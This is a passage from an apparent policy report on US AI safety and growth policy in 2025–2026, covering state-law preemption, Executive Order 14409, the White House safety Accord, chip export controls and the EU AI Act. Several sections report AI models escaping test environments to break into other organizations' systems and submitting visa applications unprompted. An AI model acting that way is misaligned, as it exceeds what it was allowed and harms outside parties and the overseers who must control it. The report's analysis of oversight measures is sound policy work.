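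On 20 March the White House published a four-page legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Jung read it as a shift in strategy from the courts to Congress. The first bipartisan draft followed in June. It would displace state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

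### One national rule or fifty

The administration's best argument for federal authority is that one state's rules affect people in other states. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a California rule for that model also shapes what Texans use, although Texans can't vote in California. Fifty different rules would also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, which can afford lawyers in every state. Jung favours federal authority and thinks both policy and constitutional law support it.

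The states answer that there is no national rule to replace theirs. After the Senate vote, Cantwell listed existing state measures, including laws against robocalls and deepfakes and rules for autonomous vehicles, and said she wanted a federal framework that still protected consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made a legal argument for the states in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can displace state law, and so can an agency using power Congress has given it, but a president's order alone can't. The argument about borders is weaker in court than in politics. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork came from other states.

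The burden on start-ups depends on the law. Colorado's law covered thousands of ordinary employers and lenders, and its reviews and assessments could well have been expensive for small ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on a handful of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and their requirements are so similar that one safety framework could satisfy most of both. For frontier models, then, a patchwork of state rules was mostly a prediction in 2025, and a federal rule as strict as SB 53 would have prevented it just as well as a lighter one. The administration asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, which suggests that it objected to the burden of state rules as well as their variety.

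### What was softened and what was only threatened

| Rule | Federal action | Result | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large training runs | Trump revoked it | No federal replacement in 2025 | Softening |
| AI Safety Institute's testing | Lutnick changed its name and tasks | Voluntary tests continue | Redirection |
| FTC order against Rytr | FTC set it aside | Order ended | Softening |
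| Colorado's AI Act | Justice Department joined a lawsuit | Enforcement blocked, narrower bill for 2027 | Softening and delay, by the state |
| SB 53 | Threat of lawsuits and lost funds | In force since January 2026 | Threat |
| RAISE Act | Threat of lawsuits and lost funds | Due to apply from January 2027 | Threat |

The federal changes removed few binding duties because Biden had left few in place. The main one removed was the reporting duty. Trump addressed the security of advanced models again in a June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* advised companies to keep complying with the California and Texas laws, which stay enforceable unless a court intervenes.

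Even in Colorado, federal pressure was only part of the cause. In the summer of 2025, months before Trump's order, state lawmakers postponed their AI act from February to June 2026 because businesses and the governor thought it too burdensome. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

It is unclear whether Trump's order weakened New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the fines down to $1 million and $3 million, dropped the ban, and signed the bill about a week after the order. The timing suggests that the order's threat influenced her, but technology companies had lobbied against the bill for months, and her version closely follows SB 53, which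 California enacted before the order. If she had feared the task force, she could also have vetoed the bill.

Threats may have had more effect on bills that never became law. Axios reported that White House officials were calling state legislators and intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills they disliked. When a sponsor drops a clause after such a call, no repeal or court order records the change, so this kind of softening is much harder to count than the Colorado case.

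## Why did the US add safety checks in 2026, and how strict are they?

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting to warn them that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model posed a cybersecurity risk. AI was rapidly getting better at finding weaknesses in software at the time. Over the next six months the Trump administration planned a process for testing frontier models before release, signed a safety agreement with six companies and created a task force to oversee it. The administration kept its goal of AI dominance throughout, so 2026 is a good test of whether that goal stops a government from adding safety checks.

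### What Mythos changed

An AI model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair a weakness or help a thief exploit it, so much depends on who gets the model first. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that some of Trump's allies therefore proposed better ways to get such models to trusted cybersecurity experts. Early access for defenders became the core of federal policy.

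Mythos also affected who in the government wanted checks. Economic ministries often have a reason to oppose safety rules, but the Treasury also has to worry about the banks, which are an obvious target for attackers. Bessent reportedly led or joined the faction that took the risk seriously (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). In the two-state game, Mythos raised the expected harm *h* for officials who would normally care most about the advantage *a*.

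The Commerce Department had already taken a smaller step earlier in 2026, when it signed agreements with frontier developers that let CAISI test their models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the executive order the White House then drafted would mostly have extended those agreements and coordinated the agencies involved.

### The order Trump would not sign

The White House sent companies a draft late on 19 May and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

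Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He also said that AI was bringing in "tremendous numbers of jobs" and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Other accounts support the China explanation, though it is also one that appeals to Trump's supporters. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, phoned him that morning and reportedly argued that a voluntary review could harden into a licensing system, slow American developers and hand China the lead. A source in Frazier and Rozenshtein's account gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation".

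The industry was divided. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Trump's political allies were divided too. Days before the ceremony, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement asked for mandatory tests of advanced models.

Sacks had some reason to worry that voluntary reviews would become compulsory. As soon as Trump signed a later version, several supporters called for this. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Congress to make the protections mandatory. But that would require a new decision by Congress or the president, and the draft ruled out using the order to create a licence. Sacks's argument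 was therefore more about what a future government might do with the process than about what the draft required.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft partly because they thought its safety checks would help economic growth. They argued that if it were cancelled, officials would still seek access to dangerous models, but through private arrangements that differed from case to case. Large companies might also delay using the newest models if they couldn't tell whether those models were safe, and a government caught unprepared by an attack might regulate in a panic.

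### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June. Its title and most of its substance match the leaked draft.

| | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Review window | Up to 90 days before release | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Same |
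| Who sets the threshold | The National Security Agency (NSA) leads | The NSA's director, after consulting other agencies |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out, in the same words |

The main known change from the draft to the signed order is a shorter window for government access before release. Fortune (2026) describes the draft's window as up to 90 days, and SiliconANGLE as at least 90. The cut may be smaller than it looks, because the draft's window ended at public release, while the signed order's ends when selected partners get the model. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 August and to the public on 1 September. Under the draft, the government could have had it from 3 June. Under the signed order, it can have it from 2 July, which is 30 days before the banks and utilities and 61 days before the public. If the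 banks and utilities get it only a week before the public, the government's access begins 37 days before public release.

Another argument for a shorter window was the testers' workload. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have had about six models to examine at once with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff to examine six at once.

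Even so, the episode is better evidence that growth goals soften safety measures than anything the United States did in 2025. The president rejected a stricter draft because of China and jobs and signed a weaker one only 12 days later, so few other things could have changed. The evidence is weaker because Sacks had left his White House job, so the request came from someone close to the industry instead of an official in charge of growth. The change also removed no duty, because developers could have ignored either version.

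The administration may have softened its plans more at an earlier stage. According to Roll Call, it had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them, though it is unclear who made that decision or why. By the time of the leaked draft, the choice was between two voluntary schemes.

### How strict is the signed order?

The text in the Federal Register gives agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access, and work with it to choose the trusted partners who will get the model next. These steps are voluntary, and the government gains no power to stop a release if its testers find something alarming.

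The framework is voluntary, but companies have some incentive to join. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalty for staying out, but warn that companies that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to models. These incentives matter most to companies that sell to the government, and would do little to persuade a developer with few federal customers and a rival about to launch.

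Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell which models fall above it or whether officials have moved it under pressure from a company. But publishing a test of hacking ability would tell attackers which skills the government fears and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, asked Trump to publish the framework that supports the order and described the process as confidential.

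Only cyber ability counts towards the threshold, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not qualify. Biden's reporting duty was broader and compulsory, but it covered test results, not access to the model.

The order's binding parts apply to the government, as does the AI article in China's Cybersecurity Law. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to find and repair software flaws. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

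The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer declines to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also reports that the order provides no new money for the work and relies on existing budgets.

According to the same briefing, the administration had taken a much tougher step by early July, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. The order applied to one company, and other developers could not tell from it when they would face the same treatment. This supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's prediction that, without settled rules, officials would intervene case by case. It also means that a frightened government will go further than the voluntary framework suggests.

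### The Accord of 29 September

Over the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. The order of 2 June was designed to address people who misuse models, but in these cases the models broke into systems without anyone asking them to.

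On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the name that Trump told agencies to use for all AI that day.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories agreed to four layers of control for frontier models:

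- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of these people.

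The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which a company's own accountants, its internal auditors, an outside firm and the board each check the work of others. But the law requires listed companies to be audited, and regulators can punish auditors who do it badly, while the Accord has no such backing. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), and the Accord's text leaves open turning the steps into law later.

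Industry had a large part in writing the Accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Zuckerberg proposed it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. He had reportedly opposed the May order four months earlier. The incidents may have changed his mind about safety, or his company, facing pressure for rules, may have preferred to write them itself, which is the kind of capture that national champions can achieve. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, so an important part of the industry is outside the agreement.

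That day, Trump also praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth" and backed building data centres quickly despite local opposition (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that trust and innovation don't conflict because "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But self-policing may be too weak to earn that trust. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

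### Who enforces it

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI in early October. Its first action concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The reporting demand was similar to what California's SB 53 already requires, and it came less than a year after Trump's December 2025 order threatened state AI laws.

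At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

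The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House published them. The first two columns below follow *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and the last column gives the least a company could do to meet each deadline.

| Deadline | Commitment | Minimum needed to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Appoint the team |
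| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract, with no date for finishing the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publish a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Adopt standards, however low |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Try to hold the meeting |

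Nobody outside the companies can legally enforce these dates. The task force can ask questions and embarrass a company that misses one, and companies have some reason to avoid displeasing the White House because it influences contracts and chip exports. The Federal Trade Commission might argue that a company that broke a public safety promise had deceived its customers, but it would have to prove this under consumer protection law, because the Accord itself carries no penalty. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may want to keep the client and so has a reason to be lenient, and the deadlines don't require anyone to publish the findings.

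The dates still give critics something to check, which the September text did not. A company that has not named an auditor by New Year's Day will have visibly broken its word. Auditors will also learn things about frontier models that a later law could require them to report.

### Tightening, redirection or both

Whether 2026 counts as a tightening depends on the starting point.

| Part of strictness | Biden's reporting duty | Executive Order 14409 | The Accord |
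|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Coverage | Models above a published computing threshold | Models above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part | Six companies |
| Risks addressed | Biological weapons, self-copying and others | Cyberattack | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, misaligned models |
| Date | October 2023 to January 2025 | Framework due in August 2026 | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
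| Enforcement | Commerce Department | None | Company boards and auditors |

US checks are stricter in practice than in 2025, when the administration had removed the reporting duty and put nothing in its place. The government now sees more models earlier and asks more of their developers. Compared with 2024, however, developers have made several promises but no longer have a legal duty to report. Levi and colleagues see the June order as partly a continuation of the voluntary testing commitments that Biden's White House obtained in 2023, with a new emphasis on cybersecurity. The Accord goes further than those commitments by adding outside auditors and board committees, but it is also voluntary.

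The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The June order fits this description well. But there is little evidence that cyber work displaced work on biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI was already testing for. Federal attention to some other risks, such as discrimination, did fall, but that happened in 2025. The Accord and the task force's planned report then extended the agenda to biological risk and loss of control. The 2026 changes therefore look more like a gradual expansion that began with cyber risk than a permanent shift toward it.

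The US took up the risks in the same order as the scares. Mythos led to a review of cyber abilities, and models that broke into other systems led to commitments on alignment. This closely resembles China's trigger-based regulation and has the same weakness on biological risk, which the American list includes only as a promise.

The growth goal seems to have made the checks less binding without preventing them. Trump cited it when he rejected the May draft, and he ruled out licensing in the same order that created the review. A lack of legal power doesn't fully explain this, since Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make reporting compulsory. But a general dislike of regulation would have produced much the same result, and Trump's two motives are hard to separate. Vice President JD Vance expressed both motives when he said in May that the administration was trying to "balance that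 safety against innovation".

### What Congress might add

Only Congress can give these checks lasting legal force. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, co-sponsored it. In the House, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

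The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would displace state AI laws for three years. Congressional Research Service analysts describe it as outlining frameworks for transparency and assessment and security tests for frontier models. Whether such a package would make the rules stricter depends on which state rules it displaces. If a federal law required developers to publish a safety framework but set no fine for ignoring it, and also displaced SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the largest developers would face weaker enforcement than before, even though it would be the first general federal law on frontier models.

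More proposals followed in the autumn, including a November revision of the FRONTIER Act, an outline for a SAFE AI Act, and Senate talks on blocking unsafe releases. A power to block releases would matter most, because it would settle in advance what happens when a model fails its tests. Under the June order, a developer may release a model to its partners on day 31 even if the NSA reported unfavorable findings on day 30.

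Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Trump can veto their bills, so a law will probably need his consent or a large bipartisan majority. Mandatory testing already has Republican sponsors. The administration wants federal law to override state AI laws, and the new majority could ask for binding safety duties in return.

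## Do US chip subsidies and export controls make AI safer?

The strictest federal AI rules in the United States concern chips. A company that knowingly sends advanced chips to China without a licence commits a crime, whereas a developer can decline the voluntary review of June 2026 without penalty. The government subsidizes chip factories and speeds up data centre construction at home, and uses export controls to keep the best chips from rivals, above all China. Some people who worry about catastrophic risk support the controls because they think a secure American lead would leave time for caution. Others think the controls do nothing to prevent accidents in the United States.

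### Money and permits at home

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 is the largest of the domestic measures. The others came in 2025, some alongside the AI Action Plan.

| Measure | What the government offers | Main conditions | Condition on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | $39 billion for chip factories | No new advanced chip production in China for ten years; childcare plans and profit sharing for large grants | None |
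| Biden's data-centre order, January 2025 | Federal land | Clean power, security standards | Evaluation of models' national-security risks |
| Trump's permitting order, July 2025 | Faster permits and environmental reviews | Large projects only | None |
| AI export programme, July 2025 | Federal backing for packages of American chips, models and applications | American companies lead the package | Measures to protect models and systems from attack |
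| Intel stake, August 2025 | $8.9 billion, mostly unpaid grants | The government gets about 10% of the shares | None |

The CHIPS Act's lack of an AI safety condition matters little, because a chipmaker can't know which models its chips will train. Data centres are a better place for such a condition, and Biden tried to set one in his last week in office. Trump revoked Biden's order six months later, in an order that also sped up permits. The export programme still has a security condition, but it only protects models from theft and hacking and doesn't require anyone to test what they can do.

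The government loosened its conditions further in the Intel deal, dropping the profit-sharing and repayment terms on grants Intel had already received. As a shareholder, the government now gains when Intel sells more chips.

The US government would have had the leverage to ask for more on safety. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of China and the US by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at nearly 82% of US providers' cloud revenue in mid-2025. A safety condition on these three companies would have reached most of that market. But the paper also describes the government as dependent on them for its AI strategy, which makes demands on them risky.

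### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower chips to stay under the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slower still.

The Biden administration replaced this approach with a worldwide system in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the system, which became known as the diffusion rule. Close allies could buy chips freely. Most other countries got a quota, and applications above it would be refused. Large cloud companies could get general permission to build abroad if they kept at least 75%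 of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any other single country.

The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave reasons that were partly about safety in the ordinary sense, including an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

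The control was therefore a narrow safety rule as well as a trade measure. It applied only to weights that left the country, so a developer could keep the same weights on a poorly protected server in California. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models weaker than the best of those open models. The second exemption makes sense because controlling a weaker model gains little when a stronger one is free, but it meant that the control's scope would shrink each time the best open models improved.

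BIS delayed the rule's compliance date until 15 May 2025, saying this would best further American technological leadership. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement came amid protests from industry and allied governments. The delay gave the next administration time to drop the rule before companies had to comply.

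Commerce continued to put pressure on China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists the guidance on preventing chip diversion that Commerce published the same day it announced the rule's withdrawal. The control on model weights remained in the regulations but was not enforced. The law firm Pillsbury says companies had to judge their own legal risk, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an official ruling on the status of the press release announcing the withdrawal.

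BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the weight control. It kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips and an exception that helps chip manufacturers, so officials could have kept the weight control too. Nothing suggests that industry or allies objected to the weight control in particular, since they mostly complained about limits on chip sales.

### Chips for a share of the revenue

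Trump's officials stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for 25%.

BIS put the new policy into law in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then it had presumed that it would refuse H200 licences for China. From 15 January 2026 it would decide case by case, if the exporter certified that:

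- American customers would not wait longer for chips, and chip factories would not divert capacity from them;
- shipments to China and Macau would not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote use;
- an independent American laboratory had checked the chips' performance.

The first two conditions are industrial policy, because they protect the supply of chips to American buyers. The laboratory test in the last condition only confirms that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. None of the four conditions depends on whether anyone will test the models that the buyer trains.

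The cap is also generous. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could have sold 500,000 to China. Running at full speed, these would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two days. Real clusters run well below full speed, but even at a third of that speed, the chips would take about a week.

Taking a 25% share of the revenue from H200 sales to China doesn't make the chip less useful to a military laboratory. It gives the Treasury a reason to want the sales, which is the opposite of what a licensing system normally needs. The revenue is a poor reason to allow the sales if the government believes the chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, and there was no reason for the ban if the chip is harmless.

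### Who argued what over remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could get American computing power in three ways. It could apply to import H200s under the January rule. It could try to buy chips for a subsidiary abroad, though BIS still reviewed those licence applications with a presumption of refusal (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). Or it could rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia, which companies generally treated as needing no licence.

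The government closed most of the third route after a dispute that pitted its security goals against trade and diplomacy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives most of the sequence:

1. In 2024 Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia, over possible export violations.
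2. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.
3. Also in 2025, Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. He told Congress that cloud services gave China a way around the controls, and the House passed the bill.
4. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict chip exports to the company.
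5. On 16 November the administration issued a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Commerce issued the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd for an agency's own press release. Commerce and the Justice Department answered Bessent's charge with a joint statement listing what they had done about Megaspeed since 2024.

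Trump said he understood both sides. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, which had a fragile trade truce with the United States. Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet Xi Jinping.

Huang, who soon returned as chief executive, gave Nvidia's side to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, as long as Americans get the best chips first. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told senators people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. It also reports that during the investigation Trump phoned Huang twice while he was away, and Vice President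 JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

In this dispute the Treasury, an economic ministry, pushed for the stricter rule. Commerce, which both promotes and polices American exports, was slower to act. If Trump was right, its reason was more diplomatic than economic, although a trade truce also has economic value. Neither department argued about AI accidents.

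### What the November rule does

BIS now requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Computing power is significant if its total processing performance, a score that combines chips' speed with the precision of their arithmetic, is above 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

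The threshold is low. At full speed, 760 H200s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers clusters far smaller than those needed to train a frontier model. It also covers companies that only want to run models for customers. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper.

The rule also favours American cloud companies. BIS added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It exempted qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so they can build in those countries with less paperwork than local companies.

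The document that further restricted China's access to chips also repealed the control on model weights. This was a clear redirection of federal effort from preventing the misuse of powerful models to controlling who owns the computers.

### The defence bill

Congress wants to go further. In July, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan to add this and two other measures to the bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

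On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
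- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after giving those countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Commercial interests have already changed the last of these. An earlier version banned servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one lets companies ask for permission. With the White House's backing, Nvidia also defeated a similar bill, the Gain AI Act, in 2025. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that the NDAA's chip provisions would harm American chip companies.

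The smuggling scandal seems to have weakened that case. As of 4 December, party leaders in both chambers had agreed to include the measures, but Congress had not yet voted.

### Does a lead buy time?

People who see export controls as safety policy argue that a developer who fears a close rival will skip tests it would have time to run with a year's lead. They see computing power as the one input to AI that a government can count and block at a border, so they expect chip controls to lengthen the lead and allow more time for caution. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls for this reason.

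In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in a dataset of about 500 large AI clusters, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's capacity. It also counted clusters by location, so China's share left out the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, and they appear to rent a good deal. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad.

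If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a rival with a fifth of the leader's computing power would reach any given size about 14 months later. The rival could shorten this delay with better algorithms or by concentrating its scarce chips on one model. Chinese developers have done well with less computing power. Jernite and colleagues counted twelve Chinese organizations that had trained models of at least 500 billion parameters by September 2026, compared with six American ones, and found that models from both countries top common benchmarks.

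The US may not use its lead for caution. A 90-day review before release would take up about a fifth of those 14 months, but Trump rejected a review of that length in May 2026, treating the lead as something to protect from safety checks. The national lead also doesn't help a developer that fears losing customers to its nearest rival, which is usually another American company a few weeks or months behind. Only a rule that binds all of these companies would let them use the time for caution, and the federal government has no such rule.

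A better version of the argument doesn't require any American developer to slow down. All twelve Chinese organizations have released at least one of these large models with open weights, and users can strip the safeguards from such models. If a Chinese open model learns to find software flaws as well as Claude Mythos a year after Mythos did, banks and hospitals have that year to repair them. The June 2026 order gives trusted defenders early access for the same reason. By delaying Chinese models, chip controls do make AI safer, but only against misuse and for a limited time.

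### What the controls leave out

Critics reply that the controls target China's progress as the danger. The clearest accidents of 2026, in which models broke into other organizations' systems, happened at American companies. A ban on sales to China would not have changed what those models did. A developer could also use the controls as an excuse to resist safety rules at home by citing the threat from China.

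Another objection is that the controls speed up China's self-reliance. Chinese leaders have made core technologies such as chips a priority in the Five-Year Plan, and the memory-chip maker CXMT, which is about half state-owned, is now China's most valuable listed company. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for China. If Chinese developers switch to domestic chips permanently, Washington loses its main way to influence them.

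It is hard to say how much the controls caused China's shift to domestic chips. China began investing heavily in chipmaking years before 2022 and would have continued anyway. But the controls gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy domestic chips that were slower and less convenient, which subsidies alone had struggled to do. Loosening the controls hasn't reversed the shift. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under the January rule and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Self-reliance now has enough support in Beijing that selling China more chips would probably slow it only a little.

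The controls also make an agreement with China harder to reach, because they would keep China behind during a joint pause. But any agreement would need a way to check that nobody was secretly training a larger model, and chips are easier to track than algorithms. The tracking in the Chip Security Act could become part of that check. As drafted, it would let American officials locate exported American chips without giving Chinese officials any information about American clusters, such as those in Tennessee and Texas, so Beijing would have no reason to see it as more than surveillance.

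## How did Europe's competitiveness agenda change the AI Act?

The EU has few developers of large AI models and no chip designer like Nvidia, so its choices about growth and safety have mostly concerned one law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on it in December 2023. They amended it in July 2026, before its rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. In both negotiations, governments asked for lighter rules to help European companies compete. All three institutions publish their positions, so it is easier to see what changed and who wanted it than in China or the United States.

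### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI by the harm it could do:

- Banned uses. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may use AI for harmful manipulation or for social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct and treating them unfairly as a result.
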